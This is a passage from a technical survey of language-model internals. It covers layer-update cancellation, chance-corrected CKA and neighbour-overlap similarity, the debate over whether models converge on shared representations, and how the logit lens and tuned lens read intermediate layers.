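With r = 0.5, the cosine is 0.88 for c = −0.2 and 0.91 for c = 0.2. The shorter updates probably account for most of the high similarity in the second half.

As Csordás and colleagues acknowledge, a layer can erase old features and write new ones at the same time, and the new ones won't show up in c. Because c is a raw cosine, a fixed vector that a layer adds to every token can also look like strengthening or erasing.

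They then skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the later layers' updates changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers, and almost none at later tokens, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The layers in the second half mostly work on the next word independently of one another, which could explain why deleting some of them damages text prediction more than MMLU. MMLU is multiple-choice, so accuracy depends only on which option scores highest, and that can stay the same while the rest of the distribution gets worse.

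Csordás and colleagues call it wasteful to spend half the network on refining probabilities. That is a reasonable complaint about how models use their depth, but it doesn't mean the layers have no effect.

### Layers that undo their predecessors

A layer can also make a large change that the next layer partly reverses. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* compares the updates that neighboring layers add to the residual stream for the same token. Over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine similarity between neighbors' updates averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively aligned. GPT-2 and the Phi models didn't show the pattern.

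The researchers judged the size of −0.2 against the second section's comparison between different tokens, where the mean cosine was −0.004. This mismatched-token baseline keeps any direction that a layer adds to all tokens and removes only the connection between updates to the same token. If one layer added a fixed vector and the next subtracted it, the mismatched cosines would also be clearly negative. Their mean is close to zero, so the opposition must depend on the particular token.

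A short calculation shows why clustered updates double the baseline's standard deviation, from the 0.016 of an even spread to 0.033. Let pᵢ be the share of a layer's variance that lies along its i-th principal component. For two independent vectors with mean zero and the same shares, and with lengths that don't vary too much,

variance of the cosine ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ²

With an even spread, each share is 1/d and the sum is 1/d. Any concentration makes the sum larger. In Llama, the first 500 to 800 components hold 80% of the variance. If we spread that 80% evenly over 650 components and the other 20% over the remaining 3,446, we get

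0.8²/650 + 0.2²/3446 ≈ 0.0010

The standard deviation is then about 0.032, almost exactly what the researchers measured. A cosine of −0.2 is about 6 standard deviations below the baseline, rather than the 13 that an even spread would give, but chance is still a very poor explanation for it.

Comparing mismatched tokens can't establish whether the second layer responds to the first or both respond to something else. The researchers therefore multiplied the first layer's update by factors from 0 to 2 before passing it on. The second layer's opposition to the update increased roughly linearly with the factor, which is good evidence that the second layer responds directly to the first.

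The opposition is also learned, unlike the high similarity that the architecture produces by itself. It was absent 5% of the way through OLMo 7B's training and had started to appear by 21%. The researchers used a matrix to approximate each layer's response to small changes in its input, and found that the layer cancels some directions of the previous update almost completely while reinforcing others. They propose that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they didn't test this explanation.

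Corrections like these also complicate deletion experiments. If one layer exactly cancelled the previous layer's update, deleting both would change nothing, but deleting only one could do serious damage. Hinostroza and colleagues found that a layer's importance depends on which other layers are present. Deleting a single layer can instead make its usual contribution look smaller than it is. When the researchers removed a layer's update completely, the next layer often added something in the same direction.

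## When is similarity between whole layers or models more than chance?

Scores such as CKA compare how two layers or models arrange the same inputs. A fixed vector that all the inputs share doesn't affect these scores, but unrelated models can still get high ones. How high they get depends on layer width, the number of inputs and how many layers the researcher tried.

### Two ways to compare arrangements

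To compute linear CKA, one runs n inputs through both models and takes one vector per input from each, such as the average of a text's hidden states in one layer. After subtracting each layer's mean vector, one calculates the dot product of every input with every other input and with itself. This gives an n × n table for each layer, K for the first and L for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, read as lists of n² numbers:

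CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap depends only on the order of the distances. Each input has a list of its k closest other inputs in each layer, and its score is the fraction of those k that appear on both lists. If k = 10 and the lists have 3 inputs in common, the score is 0.3. The overlap is the average score over all inputs.

CKA's centering step removes a shared mean completely, but leaves the variances as they are. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, write CKA in terms of principal components to show the consequence:

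CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ λ′ⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance along the first layer's i-th component, uᵢ is the list of the inputs' positions along it (scaled to length 1), and the primes mark the second layer. Because CKA multiplies the variances, large components get far more weight than their share of the total variance. Suppose two layers share one component with a variance of 100, and each has 99 others with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other layer. CKA is then 10,000/10,099, or 0.99, although about half of the variance in each layer has no counterpart in the other.

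### Blocks of similar layers

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith trained ResNets, which are convolutional image networks, of many widths and depths and computed CKA between all pairs of layers within each network. In wide or deep networks, a long run of later layers had very similar representations. They called this the block structure. It also appeared in narrower networks trained on less data, so it depends on a network's size relative to the amount of training data.

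The similarity of the layers in a block suggests that they are redundant, and deleting some of them caused little loss of accuracy. But subtracting the first principal component nearly eliminated the blocks. Blocks from networks that differed only in their random starting weights were also unlike one another.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced that component to a small group of images. Most test images had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another with the same design they had white ones. A plain blue picture activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did. When the researchers left out the 10% of images with the largest values, the block disappeared in all three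 networks they examined, so the high CKA had reflected how the layers represented a minority of the images. In one of the networks, leaving out 1% was enough.

Both studies used a version of CKA with a chance level of about zero. The block structure is therefore not a chance effect, and correcting for chance won't remove it.

These experiments covered only convolutional networks, but massive activations could produce the same effect in language models because these activations stay nearly constant through most of the layers. If CKA is computed over individual tokens, including first tokens, all these layers should look almost identical regardless of what happens to the other tokens. Averaging over each text doesn't necessarily help, because the first token's vector contributes less to a long text's average than to a short one's. Without further preprocessing, CKA could therefore largely measure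 text length.

This doesn't explain every block in a transformer. The speech transformers from the first section also showed blocks under mutual nearest neighbors. That score gives every input the same weight, so a few extreme inputs can't produce such blocks by themselves.

### Why wide layers look alike

Suppose two layers each represent n inputs as vectors of d coordinates, and every coordinate is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. A vector's dot product with itself is about d, while its dot product with another vector in the same layer is typically about ±√d. For d = 4,096, each layer's table of dot products has values of about 4,096 on the diagonal and about ±64 elsewhere. The two tables look alike because both have large diagonals.

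In the numerator of CKA, the diagonal contributes nd² and the other products cancel on average. Each sum in the denominator is about nd² + n(n − 1)d, so

chance level of CKA ≈ d/(n + d)

Two unrelated layers with 4,096 coordinates each have a CKA of about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs. With 100,000 inputs, it falls to 0.04.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call this the width confounder because wider models look more similar to everything. It also inflates the scores of models that are related. They prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the CKA of two partly related random representations approaches 1 as the width grows. Nearest-neighbor overlap doesn't have this problem because its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbors among 1,000 inputs.

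Real layers don't spread their variance evenly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the chance level for any two layers A and B:

chance level of CKA = √(D_A · D_B)/(n − 1)

D is a layer's effective dimension, 1/Σᵢ pᵢ², where pᵢ is again the share of the variance along the i-th principal component. A layer with its variance spread equally over 100 directions has D = 100. In the example with one large component and 99 small ones, D is only 3.9. The chance level for 1,000 inputs is therefore 0.004, while the actual CKA is 0.99. A dominant component that two layers share can therefore both raise CKA and lower its chance level.

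Debiased CKA fixes the width problem by leaving out the diagonals and adjusting the centering to match. Its average over random pairings is zero, so it can be slightly negative. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend it for comparing networks with brain recordings, which usually have far more measurements per sample than samples. With ordinary CKA, many layers of a network falsely appeared to match the recordings about equally well.

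### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs. If the models were unrelated and the pairs independent, about 38 pairs would pass a test at the 5% level. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller, but it still grows with depth. When Gröger and colleagues generated unrelated random layers, the maximum CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

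Their correction, which they call null calibration, handles width and depth together:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the maximum.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Each vector in the other model now has the wrong partner.
3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
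5. Pool the original maximum with the shuffled ones and find the threshold τ that 95% of them don't exceed. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st smallest of 201 values.
6. Report (maximum − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if that is negative.

A maximum of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, and a perfect score of 1 stays 1.

Step 3 has to repeat the search because otherwise it would compare the best of 768 scores with an ordinary score from one pair. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough, since the result still rose with depth. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the resemblance between layers of the same model, which determines how many independent chances the search effectively has.

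The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but tokens from the same text aren't. Shuffling them individually would destroy the relations within each text as well as the pairing between models. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups or moving whole groups.

### Shared inputs and untrained networks

Shuffling estimates what the score would be if the two models represented each input in unrelated ways. Two networks that receive the same inputs can score above this baseline without having learned anything, because both preserve some of the similarities between the inputs.

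Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found that the similarity tables of different networks correlate strongly with a table computed from the raw inputs, especially in early layers. They use regression to remove the input table from each network's table, then compare what is left. This correction could distinguish networks that had learned similar things from random networks in cases where the usual scores failed. But it also discards some agreement that matters. If pictures of ships already have similar pixels, the correction removes some of the measured similarity between two networks that both learn to group ships.

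An untrained network gives a more direct baseline, the similarity that comes from the architecture and the inputs alone. Two unrelated random networks can have similar outputs just because they receive the same inputs. For random linear maps from p evenly spread input dimensions to d outputs, CKA with unlimited data is about d/(p + d). This is 0.5 when the input and output have the same width, and close to zero only when the output is much narrower. Shuffling would correctly detect a relationship between the two networks, but that relationship comes only from their shared inputs. In a simulation by Gröger and colleagues, calibrated CKA stayed at zero for two unrelated random networks given the same random inputs, but this can't hold in general, so it doesn't make the untrained baseline unnecessary.

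| Baseline | What it rules out as the explanation | What could still explain a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs, one pair of layers | Width and number of inputs | Search over layers, shared inputs, a few extreme inputs |
| Shuffled inputs, search repeated | Width, number of inputs and search over layers | Shared inputs, a few extreme inputs |
| Zero, for debiased CKA | Width and number of inputs | Search over layers, shared inputs, a few extreme inputs |
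| Input similarity regressed out | Similarity carried over from the raw inputs | Width, search over layers, a few extreme inputs |
| Untrained networks | Architecture and shared inputs | Simple features that both models learned, such as text length |

Training can change a layer's effective dimension, and therefore the chance level of CKA, so using untrained networks as a baseline doesn't replace shuffling. One should calibrate the scores from trained and untrained networks separately before comparing them.

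### Are models converging?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on the same representation of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. Their main evidence was the nearest-neighbor overlap (k = 10) between language models given captions and vision models given the matching images, measured on 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models. When they used CKA instead, they found only "a very weak trend of alignment between models", according to a passage quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026).

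Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). Before calibration, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models was 0.86 for linear CKA and 0.85 for nearest-neighbor overlap. After calibration, it was 0.45 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap. Other global scores also lost much of their trend. Calibration therefore weakened the evidence that global similarity grows with capability, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of score.

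The models' representations also matched in which inputs are close, but not in how close they are. When Gröger and colleagues restricted CKA to very short distances, most pairs were indistinguishable from chance. They concluded that models converge on local neighborhoods and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues object that the calibration can remove a real trend. Suppose the best pair of layers scores 0.50 and has a chance level of 0.10, while another pair scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40. The observed maximum comes from the first pair and the shuffled maxima come from the second, so the calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.17. Calibrated alone, the first pair would get 0.44. If the second pair's chance level is 0.45 in a larger model, the calibrated score drops to 0.09 even though the best match is just as good. The procedure is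 still a valid test of whether two models are related at all, but it is a questionable way to compare the strength of that relation across model sizes.

They measured the rank correlation between language-model size and maximum CKA in four model families:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
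| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than its chance level. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead (the middle or the last), calibration didn't reverse the trend in any family. However, the choice of layers doesn't fully explain the reversals. In LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, contrary to their prediction. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

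The results for debiased CKA are harder to reconcile. Its chance level is already zero, so calibration should barely affect it. Shi and colleagues found that its trends moved by 0.06 or less, but Gröger and colleagues report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. Such a large change is surprising because debiased scores of shuffled pairs have a standard deviation of only about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Until someone explains the difference, it's unclear whether global similarity stops growing with capability.

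### Is the remaining agreement local?

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs with the smallest total link length, and measured how many links two models shared. This overlap generally increased with model size, even after calibration. They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. The stricter they made this penalty, the flatter the trend became, and the same happened with nearest neighbors.

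The distance result is informative, but the spanning tree is a less global measure than it sounds. It always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links shared between vision and language models. This explains why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between tree overlap and ordinary neighbor overlap. The remaining links overlap more than chance in nearly all model pairs, but no trend with model size has been established.

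The neighborhoods may not be very local either. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, and in such a small collection these can include images that have little to do with one another. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched much larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 candidates to 0.008 among 15 million. The lower overlap is still thousands of times chance, but it means that more than 99% of the neighbors differ. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections.

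When Koepke and colleagues instead let k grow with the collection to cover the closest 1%, the overlap stayed stable. At that scale, better language models still had more neighbors in common with vision models. With k fixed at 10 and a million candidates, this trend disappeared. Models that represented the world the same way would have similar neighbors at every scale, so these results support a shared coarse organization, roughly at the level of categories, but not a single common representation.

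Even the coarse trend may be leveling off. Koepke and colleagues added newer language models to the original comparison and found that these models' agreement with vision models no longer rose with their scores on reasoning benchmarks. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. The original paper had anticipated a limit on agreement when images and captions don't correspond one to one.

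The neighbor trend also depends on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing vectors. With clipping, Shi and colleagues found that the correlation between size and similarity in the middle layers of BLOOMZ was 0.84 for neighbor overlap and 0.70 for CKA. When they only scaled the vectors to equal length, the correlations became −0.92 and −1.00. Clipping limits rogue dimensions, which might explain the reversal. All four correlations use scores with the shuffled average subtracted, so correcting for chance doesn't prevent the reversal.

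## Why does the logit lens misread early layers?

The logit lens is meant to show what a layer's vectors encode, which even a well-calibrated similarity score can't do. It relies on the assumption that every layer encodes information the way the final layer does, which is often false in early layers.

The lens became popular through GPT-2, where it works unusually well. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and decoded its intermediate layers. After "GPT-3, an", some of them gave "enormous" or "massive". After "an aut", they gave "oreceptor" before later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". Very early layers often gave words with no visible connection to the text, such as "Garland". (According to a commenter, a paper on BERT had introduced essentially the same technique a few months earlier.)

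nostalgebraist also explained how the method could fail. One can imagine a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 does, but in which each layer starts by rotating the vectors in some arbitrary way. The rotations would lose no information, but the intermediate readouts would make no sense.

### The missing updates

If F₁ to Fₙ are the updates that the remaining layers will add to a hidden state h, then

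final logits = LayerNorm(h + F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) · W_U

This is how Belrose and colleagues derive the logit lens, which sets every F to zero. To see when that is harmless, split the sum of the updates into three parts:

F₁ + … + Fₙ = b + Ch + r

Here b is the same for every text, Ch is the part that a fixed matrix C can predict from h, and r is the rest. Much of r is new information, such as what later layers bring in from other tokens, and a readout of layer 10 should leave that out. Leaving out b and Ch is a problem because b carries no information about the text and Ch may only re-encode what h already contains. The split isn't perfect, since a fixed matrix can also improve the prediction, for example by making "the" more likely after "of". The tuned lens, covered in the next section, learns a correction for both b and Ch.

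The missing updates can be large. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They found that the updates got longer with depth, growing by up to a factor of ten in roughly the last fifth of the layers.

### A bias toward certain words

Suppose an early state gives "Garland" a logit of 3 and "the" a logit of 1, and the later layers add 4 to "the" in every text. The model predicts "the", but the lens shows "Garland" because it leaves out the added 4. "Garland" was never a meaningful candidate, since the early layers' logits only need to be sensible after the later layers add that constant.

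Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of error by averaging the lens's probability for each token over many texts, then doing the same with the model's final probabilities. They defined the lens's bias as the KL divergence between the two averages, which was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The lens therefore gave tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by the model's own predictions.

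For comparison, the bias between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits. The smaller model predicts much less accurately, but it gives each token about the same average probability as the larger one. A readout that didn't use the context and always gave each token its average probability would have zero bias, so a lack of information about the next word can't alone explain the 4 to 5 bits of bias in early layers.

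The lens used in this measurement also included GPT-Neo's last layer, a change nostalgebraist introduced in 2021 because the plain lens failed on these models. Even with this change, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in Belrose and colleagues' example.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" argues that a biased lens can't be showing a rational agent's beliefs updating on evidence, because anyone who knew the bias could predict which way those beliefs would move. That is a good reason not to read every change between layers as a change in the model's beliefs. But we can't tell from the size of the bias which mechanism is responsible, since a missing constant, faulty normalization and a change in encoding could all contribute.

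### Outliers and the final normalization

The final normalization divides a vector by the standard deviation of its own entries, so a single large coordinate shrinks all the others. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates, most of them around 1 in size, changing one to 640 raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 10, so the other coordinates shrink tenfold. If those coordinates gave one token a 5-logit lead over another, or odds of 148 to 1, the lead falls to 0.5 logits, or odds of 1.6 to 1.

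The large coordinate also has a value of about 64 after normalization. It raises the logit of every token whose output vector has a sizable entry of the same sign in that coordinate, whatever the text is about. A model can avoid both effects in its real output by cancelling the coordinate before the end, as many do with massive activations, but the lens reads the state before the cancellation.

The normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor suited to the final layer's values. According to a 2026 forum post, *an exploration of the j lens*, these factors shrink some directions in Gemma 4 about 30 times more than others. If an early layer stored something important in one of the directions that shrink most, the lens would nearly erase it.

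### Drift in the covariance

Belrose and colleagues tested whether layers use the same directions by comparing their covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. They measured the cosine similarity between two layers' matrices, much as CKA compares matrices of dot products. For example, if one layer has variances of 9 and 1 along two axes and the next layer swaps them, the similarity is (9·1 + 1·9)/(81 + 1), or about 0.22.

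In Pythia 12B, two outlier coordinates enter at layer 4 and dominate the covariance. With them removed, the covariances of two layers gradually became less similar as the distance between the layers increased. The final layer often differed sharply even from the layers just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it reads every layer as if it were the last.

A change in covariance doesn't prove that a layer has re-encoded old information, because adding new information also changes the covariance. But Belrose and colleagues found that a readout trained on one layer and applied to another lost more accuracy when the two layers' covariances were less similar (rank correlation −0.78).

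### A state that holds the right answer

A simple example is a model with two coordinates and four possible answers, ignoring normalization. The output vectors are (4, 0) for Paris, (0, 4) for Rome, (−4, 0) for Berlin and (0, −4) for Madrid. An early layer computes the right answer but stores it a quarter turn away from that answer's output vector. A later layer turns it back by adding F(x, y) = (y − x, −x − y), which changes (x, y) to (y, −x).

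| Right answer | Early state | Lens readout | Final state | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (0, 1) | Rome | (1, 0) | Paris |
| Rome | (−1, 0) | Berlin | (0, 1) | Rome |
| Berlin | (0, −1) | Madrid | (−1, 0) | Berlin |
| Madrid | (1, 0) | Paris | (0, −1) | Madrid |

For Paris, the early state gives logits of 0 for Paris, 4 for Rome, 0 for Berlin and −4 for Madrid, so the lens assigns Rome a probability of 96%. The early layer already encodes the right answer, and the later layer only rotates it. The lens can therefore make it look as if the model first picks the wrong capital and later corrects itself.

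Neither measurement above would detect this error if the four answers were equally common. The lens would predict each city a quarter of the time, just as the model does, so its bias would be zero. The variance would also be equal in every direction, so the rotation wouldn't change the covariance. The error would show up only when comparing the lens's prediction with the model's for each text.

In a real model, a rotation usually makes the lens output an unrelated word. Among 50,000 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the closest to a given state typically has a cosine of only about 0.07 with it. The lens still has to rank some token first, so its top result may well be an arbitrary word such as "Garland".

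Trained models can rotate information in their earlier layers because only the last layers have to match the output matrix, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) measured how each layer responds to small changes in its input. They took the 64 input directions with the strongest effect and checked whether the effects appeared in the same directions. A score of 1 means that they did, and chance gives about 0.016. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, so the early layers mostly move strong signals into different directions.

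Training causes much of this. In OLMo 3 7B, training lowered the average score for early layers from 0.64 to 0.43, but for late layers only from 0.98 to 0.86. Fernando and Guitchounts also combined the responses of all 32 layers of Llama and found that changes at the input reached the final state along only about seven effective directions. The logit lens treats all 4,096 directions as if they passed through unchanged. These results support the rotation account, but they don't show how much of the lens's error it explains, because the 64 strongest directions aren't necessarily the ones that encode the next word.

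### Do frequent words have an advantage?

The final normalization also adds a learned vector β. If n is the normalized and rescaled hidden state and w is a token's output vector, the token's logit is

n · w + β · w

The second term is the same at every layer and for every text. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that this term has a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency in the smallest GPT-2. Removing β raised the KL divergence between that model's average prediction and the word frequencies in its training data from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest versions of GPT-2, it rose only to 0.17.

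The logit lens can therefore rank the answer highly at an early layer just because the answer is a common word. The 2026 forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, by a self-described beginner, tested this on 60 prompts with the smallest GPT-2. The median rank of the model's final prediction was between 1 and 43 at every layer. Subtracting β · w worsened the first layer's median rank from 43 to 910. That is still far better than the roughly 25,000 expected by chance, but most of the apparent success had come from word frequency.

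*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that most of the logit lens's top guesses in early layers come from outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. The paper attributes this to the tens of thousands of tokens outside that group, since an unreliable readout usually lands on one of them. Its claim that early layers promote frequent words, mentioned in the first section, comes from the tuned lens.

The length of the output vectors may also contribute to the misreading. If one token's output vector is twice as long as another's, its logits vary twice as much, and the token ranks first more often when the hidden state points in an arbitrary direction. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) plots these lengths for OLMo-1B early in training. They increased with a token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declined, so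 the most common tokens didn't have the longest vectors.

### Why is GPT-2 so readable?

nostalgebraist suggested two reasons. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave a vector alone, so information tends to stay in the same directions unless there is a reason to move it. Weight decay also favors many small changes over one large change. It penalizes squared weights, so ten steps of size 0.1 cost 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, while a single step of size 1 costs 1. These are plausible reasons for the lens to work at all, but GPT-Neo also has residual connections, so they don't explain why GPT-2 is easier to read.

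GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score its output, which might seem to keep the whole network in one vocabulary space. Models with separate matrices lack this link. When Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input and output vectors in a version of OLMo-1B with separate matrices, the average cosine was 0.012. The best rotation of one matrix onto the other raised it to 0.440. Fitting a rotation to random, evenly spread vectors would produce about 0.17 at this size (2,048 coordinates and roughly 50,000 tokens), so the input and output vectors are related but aren't just rotated copies.

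Yet the lens fails on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which also has a shared matrix, so sharing isn't enough. Lopardo and colleagues also found that early layers were harder to translate into the final prediction in the OLMo-1B version with a shared matrix than in the version with separate matrices. Even with a trained correction, the remaining error at the input layer was about 9.2 bits with the shared matrix and 7.0 bits with separate ones. The two versions had somewhat different training data, so the matrix may not be the only cause.

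When the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, the logit lens can also return the input token. A token's embedding usually has a high dot product with itself, so if the residual stream keeps the embedding, the top readout is the token the model has just read. That readout gives correct information about the hidden state but isn't a prediction of the next token. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the input token was often the top readout in more than half the layers.

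A large constant vector in GPT-Neo's embeddings may explain some of the difference. According to *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a forum discussion of a GPT-Neo model the size of the smallest GPT-2, pairs of embeddings have an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.225 in GPT-2. The embeddings have an average length of 11.4, and their mean has a length of 11. The model uses the same matrix for its output, so every output vector also contains this constant, but this adds the same amount to all the logits and does not change the predicted probabilities. The constant in the hidden state, however, favors the same tokens in every text until later layers remove it or compensate for it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this accounts for the failure in the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

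Word frequency explains some of the small GPT-2's readability but probably little of what nostalgebraist saw. Those examples came from the largest GPT-2, where β has only a weak effect, and they included "oreceptor", which is not a common token.

### Readouts from current models

Results from GPT-2 don't generalize well to newer models. In newer models, Lombardo and colleagues found that the lens's top token matched the model's final one about 1% of the time in the first fifth of the layers, 3–10% in the next three-fifths and 30–50% in the last fifth. The lens is therefore unreliable in most layers of these models, not just a few early ones. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which studies Claude models, likewise describes the logit lens's readouts in earlier layers as uninterpretable.

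With a trained correction, Lombardo and colleagues could recover the final token from layer 1 alone in 28–33% of cases. The information needed to do this must have been present at layer 1, but the model had not necessarily made a prediction by then. A layer 1 state contains the current token, and a trained map can learn which word usually follows it.

### Nonsense is not absence

A meaningless readout shows that the output matrix can't decode the hidden state, but other methods may still be able to. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested models that take in sound and video as well as text. In three of them, the logit lens showed almost no trace of the correct answer at any layer. Simple linear classifiers trained on the hidden states could still detect a misleading signal with 83–99% accuracy. The lens and the classifiers tested for different information, so their results aren't directly comparable,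 but the classifiers' accuracy does show that these layers held something relevant.

The information can also be at another token. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that defines "plasma" in one sense and then begins a second definition with the same words. The model correctly repeated "plasma", but at the position where it predicted the repeat, the word ranked low until the last few layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the word stayed highly ranked through much of the network. A later layer could have copied it from there. If so, the early readouts at the second position were accurate, because the word had not yet been copied there.

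Even when the readout makes sense, the decoded words show at most what one can recover from a hidden state, which may differ from what the model uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

For some purposes, the fixed output matrix is an advantage. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the logit lens rather than a trained lens to measure how close each layer is to a state from which the answer can be read directly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that the logit lens strongly predicts where adding a vector to the hidden states will change a model's behavior. In both cases a failed readout is a real result, because the aim is to study how well a layer matches the output matrix, not everything the layer contains.

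## What does the tuned lens correct, and what can it learn without reading the state?

The tuned lens is a logit lens that first applies a small trained map to the hidden state. Each layer's map approximates what the later layers usually add, so the unembedding matrix receives the kind of vector it was trained to decode. This makes the readouts much better, but some of the improvement requires no information from the hidden state.

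### The map and its training

Belrose and colleagues build the map in two steps. They first add a trained constant vector b to the hidden state, then also multiply the state by a trained matrix A:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

The previous section split the missing updates into a constant, a part Ch that a fixed matrix C can predict from the state h, and a remainder. The tuned lens replaces the constant and the predictable part, but not the remainder. The trained b supplies the constant, and multiplying h by A = I + C gives h + Ch, because the identity matrix I leaves every vector unchanged. In the example with four capitals, A would learn the quarter turn, so the early state (0, 1) would become (1, 0) and the lens would show Paris instead of Rome. A can also shrink a rogue dimension that the last layers would normally cancel, so that it doesn't distort the final normalization.

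Training works like this for each layer:

1. Start with A = I and b = 0, which is just the logit lens.
2. Run the model on ordinary text without changing its weights, and record the layer's hidden states and the model's final output distributions.
3. Decode Ah + b with the model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix.
4. Compute the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution, and adjust A and b to reduce it.
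5. Repeat for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens in total.

Where possible, the lenses are trained on text from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data, with a separate part kept for evaluation. Training a full set takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses the same number of training steps and tokens for newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

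Starting from the identity also affects the trained lens. *LatentLens* (2026) writes the map as h + Wh + b, with W starting at zero, so weight decay pulls the lens toward leaving the state unchanged. The matrix A = I + W then moves away from the identity only where this clearly improves the match with the final output.

Keeping the unembedding matrix fixed leaves far fewer parameters to train. In the largest GPT-2, A has 2.6 million entries per layer, while a new output matrix would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new output matrix took considerably more steps and often gave worse predictions.

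### Probes and regressions

The usual alternative to the tuned lens is a probe, a classifier trained on hidden states with true labels, such as each word's part of speech. A probe can learn to solve the task from whatever the state contains, even if the model never solves it. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, including its mistakes. If the model predicts that the capital of Australia is Sydney, training pushes the lens toward Sydney. Belrose and colleagues argue that training therefore doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned.

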